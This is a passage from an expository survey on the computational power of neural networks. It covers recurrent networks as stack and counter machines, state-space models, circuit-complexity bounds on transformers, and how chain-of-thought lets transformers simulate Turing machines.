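q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

This is the same base-4 code, with digits 1 and 3, that can store an infinite table in a real-valued weight. Here the stack is always finite, so q is rational. An empty stack gives q = 0, and the stack 1, 0, 1 gives q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

| Operation | Formula | Result when q = 55/64 |
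|---|---|---|
| Push a bit b | σ(q/4 + (2b + 1)/4) | 119/256 if b = 0 |
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Pop the top bit b | σ(4q − 2b − 1) | 7/16 |
| Test for an empty stack | σ(4q) | 1 (not empty) |

The pop gives 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the stack 0, 1. Reading the top of that stack gives σ(−1/4) = 0, and another pop leaves 3/4, the code for a stack holding only a 1.

The code works because no stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, so a line of slope 4 is steep enough to send every stack with 0 on top to 0 and every stack with 1 on top to 1. In ordinary binary, a stack holding only a 1 would have the value 1/2, and a 0 followed by enough 1s would come as close to 1/2 as we like, so no fixed slope would separate the two.

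A stack machine has to pop on some steps and leave the stack alone on others. Multiplying by a control signal would be the obvious way to do that, but these units can only add up their inputs with fixed weights. Siegelmann and Sontag use large negative numbers as switches. Let b be the top bit, and let c be 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave alone". The new value of the stack is

σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c).

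If c is 1, the first term is the popped stack and the second term is 0. If c is 0, the total inside the first term is negative, so that term is 0 and the second term is q. For q = 55/64, the formula gives 7/16 when c is 1 and 55/64 when c is 0.

The rest of the network is a finite automaton made of units. The automaton's state, the top bit and the test for emptiness determine its next state and the next stack operation. A network with one stack number is a pushdown automaton, and a network with two has the power of a Turing machine, like any automaton with two stacks. To simulate T steps of a Turing machine, the network takes 4T steps plus a number proportional to the length of the input.

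The weights stay fixed, and only the stored values get longer. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. Their earlier paper, *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), gave a bound of 100,000 units, and Siegelmann later reported a universal network with 886. Recurrent networks with rational weights and unlimited precision are therefore Turing-complete, so some questions about them are undecidable, such as whether a given unit ever reaches 0.

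In this theorem, a network can read the whole input and then run for as long as it needs. Recurrent networks in practice normally take one step per symbol and have to answer after the last one. The theorem also covers only computing functions and accepting strings, while language models assign probabilities to strings. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to language models.

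Korsky and Berwick allow only one step per symbol and use the common activation function R. Their network checks brackets of n types by storing the open ones as digits in base 2n + 1. With round and square brackets, the base is 5, a round bracket is the digit 2, and a square bracket is the digit 4. An opening bracket with digit d changes the stored number s to (s + d)/5, and a closing bracket changes it to 5s − d. On the string ([]), s goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.88, 0.4 and back to 0. Two units store s, one active after opening brackets and the other after closing brackets. Four more units record whether a closing bracket ever failed to match.

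From this they conclude that such networks, given arbitrary precision, are at least as powerful as pushdown automata. They rely on Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem that every context-free language can be obtained from a bracket language and a regular language by relabelling the symbols. This last step looks doubtful because, in the theorem's usual form, the relabelling may give different brackets the same symbol, and a network that reads the relabelled string can't determine which bracket a symbol stands for. For example, to recognise palindromes such as abba, a pushdown automaton has to guess where the middle is. The construction clearly works for languages whose symbols determine every stack move, such as balanced brackets, but not obviously for other context-free languages.

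### Finite precision

Each bit on the stack uses two binary digits of q. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold a stack of 12 bits, and a thirteenth push rounds away the bottom item. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives a limit of roughly 15 zeros, which seems slightly generous. Adding memory allows a larger stack, but its size is still limited.

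Korsky and Berwick give the general argument. A network with m units that stores each value in k bits has at most 2ᵐᵏ internal states, and the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Every recurrent network with finite memory is therefore a finite automaton, whatever its architecture or training. A small network with 256 units and 16 bits per unit has up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, which is more than 10¹²³³.

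Nobody could write out the rules of an automaton that size, and a network counts as a finite automaton whether it follows a simple rule or has an unrelated response for every state. The stronger classes are useful as idealisations. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display is also a finite automaton, but the best short description of how it adds is the general rule for addition plus a note about the limit. Similarly, it can be accurate to describe a network as a stack machine or a counting machine that fails when it runs out of digits.

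The quality of such a description depends on how soon the digits run out. A stack of 12 bits takes up 24 digits, but a counter using the same 24 digits can count exactly to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, because it needs only about log₂ n bits to reach n. For most inputs, that limit makes no practical difference.

### Networks that count

Weiss and colleagues asked which recurrent networks can count if they take one step per symbol and don't rely on ever finer fractions. They compared simple recurrent networks with two designs that use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and multiplies by other values. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each memory cell c changes to

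f × c + i × c̃,

where f and i are gates and c̃ is a proposed value between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and c̃ is 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down by one. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value, and if both are 0, it resets.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has only one gate, z, for the same job, and changes its value h to

z × h + (1 − z) × h̃.

This is a weighted average of the old value and a proposal h̃ between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. A GRU could count only by fitting more and more values into that range, which takes ever greater precision. The same is true of simple recurrent networks that squash their totals into a fixed range. A simple recurrent network that uses R instead can count with two units, one for increases and one for decreases, and compare them at the end.

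An LSTM can therefore act as a *counter machine*, a finite automaton with counters that it can raise, lower, reset and test for zero. Counter machines that take one step per symbol do not fit into the Chomsky hierarchy. One of them recognises the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no pushdown automaton can recognise. Each a raises the first counter, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second. The machine uses its states to check that the letters come in the right order, and it accepts if both counters end at zero.

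But no such machine recognises palindromes with a marked middle, such as abxba, which a pushdown automaton can recognise. A machine with Q states and k counters can be in at most Q(2n + 1)ᵏ configurations after n symbols, but there are 2ⁿ strings of n a's and b's. For example, with four states, two counters and n = 12, there are 4,096 strings but at most 2,500 configurations. At least two strings therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, so it accepts the same second halves for both, although each string needs a different one.

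Weiss and colleagues and Korsky and Berwick reach different conclusions about networks that use ReLU because they define finite precision differently. Korsky and Berwick fix the total number of bits per unit and prove that these networks are exactly as strong as finite automata. Weiss and colleagues say the networks are stronger, but they allow the counters to keep growing, so their theorem describes a family of networks in which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

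LSTMs can also learn this solution, though imperfectly. Weiss and colleagues trained one on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. It was right up to n = 256, after which small errors in its gates added up and it began to accept strings with one b too many.

In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) turn the comparison into a general ranking. They analyse *saturated* networks, the limit of a network as all its weights grow in proportion. In that limit, S-shaped activation functions become steps and gates are fully open or fully shut. They then count the configurations a network can reach after n symbols, and express the count in bits.

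| Memory after n symbols | Saturated networks and other machines | Comparable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Simple recurrent networks, GRUs | Finite automaton |
| About log n bits | LSTMs, quasi-recurrent networks | Counter machine |
| About n bits | Networks with an added stack, weighted automata | Machine that can store its whole input |

The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) in the second row is a relative of the LSTM that takes less computation. Its gates depend only on the last few symbols, not on its memory, so it can count but can't react to the count. An LSTM can recognise the language of strings that begin with aⁿbⁿ, for some n above 0, and continue in any way, because it can set a flag when its counter returns to zero. Merrill and colleagues prove that a single-layer saturated QRNN can't recognise this language, however powerful the classifier that reads its final state.

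Two short strings show why, for a QRNN whose gates depend only on the current symbol. The string abab is in the language and baab is not. If neither letter resets a counter, both strings end with the same count, because they contain the same letters and the order of additions doesn't matter. If either letter resets it, that letter's occurrence in the final ab erases any earlier difference. Either way, the QRNN finishes in the same state for both strings. A second layer removes the problem for this language, apart from a technicality about the empty string.

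Weighted automata, in the bottom row, are finite automata with a number on each transition. They multiply the numbers along each path and add the results over all paths. One such automaton can compute the value of a binary number by doubling its running total at each step and adding the new bit. After n bits there are 2ⁿ possible totals, one for each input, so the total records the whole input. Merrill and colleagues show that simple recurrent networks, GRUs, QRNNs and LSTMs can't do this, because their values either stay within fixed bounds or grow by at most a fixed amount per step.

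All of these rankings compare expressivity, and most apply to saturated networks, which trained networks only approximate. Merrill and colleagues leave unsaturated networks for future work, but conjecture that what those networks can learn follows a similar ranking.

### Brackets nested to a fixed depth

For brackets, limiting the nesting depth is a more natural idealisation than assuming an unbounded stack. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study strings with k types of bracket nested at most m deep. Both limits are fixed, so the language is regular and a network with finite memory can handle it. The remaining question is how large the network has to be.

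Counting the possible sequences of open brackets gives a lower bound on memory. With k types of bracket and a maximum depth of m, there are 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ sequences, and telling them apart takes roughly m log₂ k bits. For two types of bracket and a depth of 50, that is 51 bits. A network with a separate unit for every state, like Korsky and Berwick's, would need quadrillions of units.

Hewitt and colleagues prove that a number of units proportional to m log k is enough for both simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For example, a few hundred threshold units can store and update 50 slots, using two units per slot to record whether it is empty or holds a round or a square bracket. An opening bracket shifts everything down one slot and fills the top one, and a closing bracket shifts everything back up.

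The resulting network is a finite automaton with about two quadrillion states. It is also a stack with room for 50 items, which is a far more useful description for understanding what it does. The network spreads its memory over many units with two settings each, so it doesn't need the high-precision fractions that made the Siegelmann–Sontag stack fail after 12 items.

### State-space models and other linear recurrences

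Ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train on long texts because each step has to wait for the previous one. A newer group of architectures, which includes the state-space models S4 and Mamba, avoids the wait by making the recurrence linear. At each symbol the network changes its list of numbers h to Ah + b. The matrix A and the list b may depend on the current symbol but not on h. Two steps in a row combine into a single step of the same form:

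A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 symbols. Weighted automata are also linear recurrences, with an unrestricted matrix for each symbol. The QRNN updates its memory with a diagonal matrix, so each number in h changes independently of the others. Mamba also uses diagonal matrices, to reduce computation.

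Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this saving limits what the models can compute. S4, Mamba and similar models stay within TC0 for any fixed number of layers, even if their precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. They therefore can't track an arbitrarily long series of shuffles of five objects, if the usual assumption about TC0 is correct. Part of the reason is that diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but the result of the shuffles depends on their order. The title refers to an "illusion" because these models seem to carry a state through the text, as older recurrent networks do, but can't keep track of even this simple one.

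A simple recurrent network can track the order of five objects as they are shuffled. There are 120 possible orders, so if each input symbol is one of two kinds of shuffle, Korsky and Berwick's construction needs 120 × 2 = 240 units. A state-space model with fixed precision is a finite automaton, like every network with finite memory, but there are small finite automata that it can't simulate.

Some linear models can't recognise the strings with an even number of 1s. Suppose that at each 1 the model multiplies a number h by a and adds b, where a is between 0 and 1. During a long run of 1s, h moves in only one direction, and at finite precision it eventually stops changing. After that, h is the same whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If a can be negative, the model can easily solve the problem with a = −1 and b = 0, which makes h change sign at every 1.

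Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. At finite precision, linear networks whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues can't solve the even-1s problem. (The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or flips certain directions.) Allowing eigenvalues down to −1 solves it, but a diagonal matrix still can't swap two entries of h, because swapping requires mixing them. A matrix that swaps entries u and v also has an eigenvalue of −1, because it reverses the sign of u − v. Grazzi and colleagues show that products of matrices of roughly this kind are enough for every regular language.

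Any reordering of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a layer that multiplies four swap matrices for each symbol can follow the shuffles. In the DeltaProduct architecture, from Siems and colleagues (2025), the designer chooses how many matrices of this kind to apply per symbol, and each extra one adds computation. Peng and colleagues (2025) reach the same class with a different architecture, RWKV-7, a linear recurrent language model that they prove can recognise every regular language with a fixed number of layers.

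## Proofs about transformers that answer in a single pass

A recurrent network takes one step per symbol, so a longer text gets more steps. A 32-layer transformer processes ten tokens or ten thousand with the same 32 layers. A longer text makes each layer wider, because the layer processes more positions in parallel, but it adds no depth. A family of Boolean circuits with fixed depth grows in the same way. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give this as the main reason circuit classes suit transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks machines that work through a string in sequence.

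The basic theorems are about a transformer that reads its whole input and answers yes or no after one forward pass. A transformer that writes intermediate steps before answering can do much more.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

In the three circuit classes that matter most here, the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the number of input bits, n.

- AC0: the depth is fixed, and the gates are AND, OR and NOT. An AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
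- TC0: the same, plus majority gates. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1, for any k.
- NC1: AND and OR gates take only two inputs each, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n.

PARITY, the language of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, shows how NC1 and TC0 circuits differ. An NC1 circuit can combine the bits with XOR in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds. A TC0 circuit can instead count the 1s with n threshold gates, where the kth gate outputs 1 if the string has at least k 1s. For 10110, the first three gates output 1 and the last two output 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

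A constant-depth circuit could recognise PARITY, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s, by using one AND gate for each such string, but that takes more than half a billion gates for 30 bits. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no AC0 circuit family recognises PARITY. TC0 circuits can, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. TC0 is contained in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

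### Why a single pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if each value it computes has at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the length of the text and c is a constant. The theorem covers a scaling family, but the precision grows slowly, since doubling n raises the limit by only c bits. Precision has to grow somewhat for attention to spread evenly over the whole text, because at fixed precision a weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough.

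The main tool in the proof is a lookup table. A value of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible settings, so a circuit can include a separate AND gate for each one. For each output bit, an OR gate then combines the AND gates for the settings where that bit should be 1. Any function of such a value therefore has a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3. With c = 2 and n = 1,024, for example, the value has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows.

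The circuit for one layer goes through the same steps as the layer itself:

1. Score every pair of positions with lookup tables (depth 3).
2. For each position, add up its n scores (depth D, a constant).
3. Divide each score by that total and multiply by the information at the scored position, again with tables (depth 3).
4. Add up the n results (depth D).
5. Apply the feedforward network with another table (depth 3).

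The circuit handles all positions in parallel, so a layer has depth 9 + 2D. Turning the tokens into numbers adds 3 to the depth at the start. A 32-layer transformer becomes a circuit of depth 291 + 64D, whatever the length of the text. Only the two additions of n numbers need majority gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that the circuits are uniform, meaning that a Turing machine whose memory grows only with log n can write out the nth circuit. Without a uniformity condition, even AC0 contains undecidable languages. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), they prove a stricter condition, that a machine can answer questions about the circuit's wiring in time proportional to log n. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) builds its own theorems on this bound.

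The proof doesn't use the particular weights, so it covers any attention formula and any feedforward network. For the same reason, it doesn't help anyone understand a particular transformer. The circuit it produces is far larger than the network and consists mostly of lookup tables. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that threshold circuits could be a good notation for mechanisms extracted from trained transformers, but they don't extract any themselves.

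The limits apply only to long enough inputs. A transformer in TC0 may still solve a problem outside TC0 on every text that fits in its context window, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out any particular task for a fixed system.

### How the result depends on attention and precision

Softmax, the usual attention formula, gives every position some weight. Theorists often simplify it. In *hard attention*, each position reads only the one position with the highest score. In *averaging attention*, each position averages equally over all positions tied for the highest score.

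| Assumptions | Languages the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| Hard attention | Only languages in AC0 |
| Hard attention, ties go to the rightmost position, each position reads only earlier ones, no position numbers | Exactly the star-free languages |
| Averaging or softmax attention, fixed precision | Only languages in AC0 |
| Averaging or softmax attention, precision proportional to log n | Only languages in TC0 |

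Hard attention stays in AC0 because picking out one position requires no addition. The star-free languages are the regular languages that can be defined by a sentence about which symbols occur and in what order. For example, "for any positions x and y, if x holds an a and y holds a b, then x comes before y" defines the strings with all their a's before all their b's. Strobl and colleagues note that brackets nested to a fixed depth also form a star-free language. A hard-attention transformer can therefore check two types of bracket nested 50 deep, although a finite automaton needs quadrillions of states to do this. It can't recognise PARITY, even though a finite automaton needs only two states for that.

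A transformer can count by averaging. If the last position attends equally to all positions, it gets the fraction of 1s in the string. It can then compare that fraction with a half to decide whether 1s are in the majority, which no AC0 circuit family can do.

Strobl and colleagues place averaging and softmax transformers somewhere between AC0 and TC0, but more recent work finds exact matches for transformers whose input is padded with filler tokens. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) adds polynomially many of these tokens, whose positions can represent the gates and wires of a circuit, with the position numbers recording which gate feeds which. With precision proportional to log n, such transformers can compute everything in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that, with enough padding, the class depends only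 on whether the precision is fixed or grows. Fixed precision gives AC0 and growing precision gives TC0, even if the precision and the width grow polynomially.

### The apparent contradiction over PARITY

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax transformers have a fundamental difficulty with PARITY. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that recognises PARITY for inputs of every length (*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*). The results are compatible because they are judged by different standards of success.

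Hahn showed that changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by at most a constant divided by n, the length of the input. Roughly, this is because attention averages over n positions, so each has little influence. In PARITY, flipping any bit changes the right answer, so a network that answers correctly must give "odd" and "even" almost equal probabilities on long strings. Hahn required the network to give the right answer a high probability, which is therefore impossible for long strings. Chiang and Cholak required only that the probability of "odd" be above ½ when the number of 1s is odd and below ½ when it is even.

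Their transformer has two layers. Its input has a marker at position 0 and the symbols at positions 1 to n − 1. Each position i also receives the numbers i/n and (−1)ⁱ. Let k be the number of 1s.

1. The first layer's attention averages over all positions, which gives k/n.
2. The feedforward network at position i computes [R(k − i − 1) − 2R(k − i) + R(k − i + 1)]/n, where R(z) = max(0, z). This is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
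3. The second layer reads the odd positions with slightly more weight than the even ones, does the reverse, and subtracts the second result from the first. The difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

If n is even, the size of the difference is less than 2/n². With 100 positions, the output probability for an odd string is therefore at most about 0.50005. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes.

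They can also make the network confident by using *layer normalization*, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread, turning even a tiny difference into a large one. Hahn's theorem then doesn't apply, because it assumes that a small change in a component's input can't cause an arbitrarily large change in its output. But real implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant the network again becomes less confident as strings get longer.

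The construction is also unrealistic because i/n depends on the length of the whole string. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) avoid this with a four-layer softmax transformer whose position numbers don't depend on the length. It uses no layer normalization, and it also works when each position can read only itself and earlier positions, as in a language model.

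They also prove that one layer is never enough to compute PARITY. Their proof uses *average sensitivity*, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For PARITY it is n. A single attention layer produces ratios of weighted sums of the input bits, which limits the average sensitivity of its answer to roughly √n times a power of log n, regardless of precision. Chiang and Cholak's transformer has two layers, so two is the minimum.

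### Reordering three objects and five

Transformers with weak kinds of attention have trouble recognizing PARITY, but there is another regular language that probably no fixed-depth transformer can recognize. Each string in it is a series of reorderings that together return a row of objects to its original order.

Two moves are enough to put three objects, A, B and C, in any order. One move, r, takes the first object to the end, and the other, s, swaps the first two objects.

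| Series | Orders, starting from ABC | Back at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| r s r s | BCA, CBA, BAC, ABC | Yes |
| r r s s | BCA, CAB, ACB, CAB | No |

Both series contain two of each move, so counting the moves isn't enough. A finite automaton can solve the problem with six states, one for each order.

A shallow circuit can also solve the three-object problem by counting in two stages. It first determines, for each r, whether the number of swaps before it is even or odd. It then adds up the r's, counting each as +1 after an even number of swaps and −1 after an odd number, because a swap reverses the direction in which later rotations work. The row is back in its starting order if the total is a multiple of 3 and the number of swaps is even. For example, the total is 1 − 1 = 0 for r s r s, which restores the starting order, and 2 for r r s s, which does not.

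Four objects need one more stage of this kind, but five objects can't be split into stages at all. (Mathematicians say that the group of reorderings of five objects is not solvable. The same fact explains why there is no general formula, using only arithmetic and roots, for equations of degree five.)

David Barrington showed in 1989 that reorderings of five objects can also imitate logic gates. An AND gate can be built from two reorderings, p and q, by carrying out p, q, the reverse of p, and the reverse of q. The series leaves out p and its reverse when the first input bit is 0, and q and its reverse when the second is 0, so everything cancels unless both bits are 1. With five objects, p and q can be chosen so that the result when both bits are 1 is a reordering of the same type, which can serve as the p or q of the next gate. With three objects, the result is always a rotation. Two rotations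 cancel each other in this series, so the method fails at the second level of gates.

Each level of gates makes the series four times as long. For a circuit of depth log₂ n, the final series has about n² moves, which is still polynomial. Every problem in NC1 therefore reduces to the problem of five objects. If a TC0 circuit family could solve that problem, TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

### Circuit classes and the Chomsky hierarchy

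Languages at the same level of the Chomsky hierarchy can be on different sides of the TC0 boundary.

| Language | Chomsky level | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|
| All a's before all b's | Regular | In AC0 |
| PARITY | Regular | In TC0, not in AC0 |
| Five objects back in order | Regular | In NC1, outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Balanced brackets | Context-free | In TC0, not in AC0 |
| True formulas, such as (1 AND 0) OR 1 | Context-free | In NC1, outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
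| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Context-sensitive | In AC0 |

The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is easy for circuits because each circuit handles only one input length. For length 3m, a single AND gate can check, without counting, that the first m symbols are a's, the next m are b's and the last m are c's. Strobl and colleagues also report a softmax transformer that recognises a language no pushdown automaton can recognise, in which several types of bracket each balance on their own but may cross, as in ([)].

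Researchers have proved that transformers are contained in TC0 and that PARITY is outside AC0. The exclusions from TC0 in the table depend on an unproved assumption, as do those of the harder problems that Merrill and Sabharwal list. One of these problems is Horn-clause satisfiability, which asks whether a list of facts, prohibitions and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent. It is outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. The permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has only plus signs, is an exception. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that it is outside the more uniform version of TC0, the one to which *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* confines transformers.

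The missing proofs are unlikely to come soon. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even whether TC0 = P remains open. If the two classes were equal, transformers with enough filler tokens could solve every problem in P in a single pass. Proving limits for transformers directly is also hard. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that when every position can read every other, such a proof would settle questions about shallow circuits that current techniques can't answer.

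### Letting the depth grow

All these bounds assume a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, let the number grow with the logarithm of the input length by running the same block of layers more times on longer inputs. They prove that such transformers can recognise every regular language, including the language of five objects.

The transformer combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, which is the same method that speeds up linear recurrent networks. For each move, a table with one row for each order of the objects records what the move does, and two neighbouring tables combine into one table for both moves. The transformer repeats an eight-layer block once for each round of combining and then applies nine final layers, so 1,024 moves take 10 rounds and 89 layers. If every layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5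 layers are enough for n moves, or 45 layers for 1,024 moves.

This also shows what a transformer of fixed depth can do on inputs of limited length. For any regular language, there are weights that let a 32-layer transformer recognize strings of up to 64 symbols, and weights that let an 80-layer transformer recognize strings of up to 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000 in their introduction, but they leave out the rounding up in their formula.) So even if TC0 and NC1 differ, a deep model could track five objects through a very long series of moves.

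Transformers with logarithmic depth can also determine whether a network of n points contains a path from one given point to another. They check for paths of at most one step, then two, four, eight and so on, finding each longer path by looking for a midpoint that joins two shorter ones. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 points. But their construction uses n³ filler tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

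Extra width doesn't have the same effect, because a transformer with fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially. The same is true if it writes only a logarithmic number of intermediate steps. Even with logarithmic depth, a transformer probably can't solve Horn-clause satisfiability.

In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limitations. The TC0 bound on S4 and Mamba fits this. DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 are partial exceptions, since they recognise every regular language and their steps also combine in pairs. But combining the steps for a text of n symbols takes about log₂ n rounds, like the transformer with growing depth. Tracking five objects therefore requires only a depth that grows slowly with the length of the text, rather than one step per symbol.

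### Pushdown automaton, or below a Turing machine?

A pushdown automaton is the wrong idealisation of a single-pass transformer. Some transformers recognise languages that no pushdown automaton can, such as those with crossing brackets. A pushdown automaton can also track five objects without using its stack, but a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do this for strings of every length.

It is more useful to describe a single pass as a threshold circuit with a stated depth than as "below a Turing machine", because the depth can be compared with the length of the input and the number of rounds a task needs. A single pass is below a Turing machine, but so are a finite automaton, a pocket calculator and any program with a fixed time limit. The phrase also suggests that the transformer sits at some lower level of the Chomsky hierarchy, but none of the levels fits.

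## Proofs about transformers that write intermediate steps

A single forward pass through a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0, however long the text is. But a language model can write intermediate tokens before it answers, and each new pass can use the results of earlier passes by reading those tokens.

PARITY shows how much this helps. Given the string 10110, a transformer can write a running answer, one bit for each bit of input: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each bit is the XOR of the previous bit it wrote and the next bit of the input, so a pass only has to look up two tokens and combine them. The final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd. The same method tracks five objects through any number of shuffles, if the transformer writes their order after each shuffle. The number of layers stays the same, but the number of passes grows with the input, and the written text carries the result of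 each pass to the next.

### A log of the machine's steps

In 2021, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Their transformer had a separate part for reading the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) adapted the proof to the simpler design behind current language models, with a few modifications.

Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. The transformer never writes out the tape itself, so it has to reconstruct the scanned symbol from this log. Suppose the machine starts on square 0 and the log begins:

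1. write X, move right
2. write Y, move right
3. write Z, move left

The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is on square 1. It last wrote on that square in step 2, so the scanned symbol is Y. If it had never written there, the transformer would look up the input symbol for that square. The machine's table of rules, which a feedforward network can store, gives the next token for the current state and the symbol Y.

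Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer finds the machine's position by averaging the moves recorded in the earlier tokens, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) explain in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. The average move is the position divided by the number of steps, so it is 1/3 if the machine is at position 1 after three steps. These fractions get closer together as the number of steps grows, so the precision has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same number. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, list the precision in Pérez and colleagues' proof as unbounded because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that logarithmic precision would be enough for that proof.

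Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that transformers solve exactly the problems in P if the number of intermediate steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input. A transformer can simulate a polynomial-time Turing machine because the log needs only polynomially many tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can carry out each pass in polynomial time, so it can also carry out polynomially many passes. Transformers that write intermediate steps can therefore solve Horn-clause satisfiability, which is probably too hard for a single pass. But the whole log has to stay in the window. If a Turing machine takes n² steps on an input of n symbols, its log fills a million positions for an input of 1,000 symbols.

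### The window as a queue

Much of a full log is useless because it records symbols that the machine has since overwritten. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can simulate the machine with a context window only as long as the tape the machine uses.

The proof goes through a machine that Emil Post described in 1936, a finite automaton with a queue. It removes symbols from the front of the queue and adds symbols at the back. The queue can hold a Turing machine's tape as a loop that starts at the scanned square:

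| Turing machine's move | Tape, with the scanned symbol in brackets | Queue, front first |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | A [B] C D | B C D A |
| Write X, go right | A X [C] D | C D A X |
| Write Y, go left | A [X] Y D | X Y D A |

Going right takes one queue step, which removes B from the front and adds X at the back. Going left takes longer, because the queue has to turn almost all the way round. The machine removes C and adds Y, then moves D and then A from the front to the back. It also needs to leave marks in the queue so that it can tell when to stop, but the table omits them. If the Turing machine takes t steps on s squares of tape, the queue machine needs up to about t × s steps.

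Li and Wang next fix the length of the queue at s by padding it with blanks. Every step then removes exactly one symbol and adds exactly one. Similarly, when a transformer with a window of s tokens writes a token, the new token enters the window and the oldest one drops out. So the window can act as the queue, with each token holding one queue symbol and the machine's state at the time.

The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. The next token depends only on the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest. Once the window is full, the positional encoding gives the oldest token a mark of 2, the newest a mark of 1, and all the others 0, so an attention head that reads the position with the highest mark reads the oldest token. The newest token's state is already available at the current position, and a feedforward network looks up the symbol and the state in the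 table of rules. While the window is still filling up, the newest token has the highest mark, and the network writes a blank.

In the other direction, a Turing machine can keep the last s tokens on its tape and compute each pass using an amount of tape proportional to s. Li and Wang conclude that a transformer with a window of length s(n) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in space s(n), up to constant factors, if s(n) is at least the input length n. The window can be much shorter than a full log. For example, Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, can be solved in polynomial space, but most theorists believe it requires more than polynomial time.

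Saving space this way takes more tokens, since each step of the Turing machine can take about s of them. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this number by replacing each tape with two stacks and each stack with a series of queues, each larger than the one before. The machine mostly uses the small queues. For a Turing machine with k tapes, the number of tokens per step falls from about s to about s^(6k/K), where K is the number of layers times the number of attention heads per layer. With two tapes and K = 6,000, which is realistic for a large model, the exponent is 0.002, and s^0.002 is at most 2 for any s up to 2⁵⁰⁰.

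### Softmax attention and low precision

These proofs use hard or averaging attention, but two results from 2026 deal with softmax directly.

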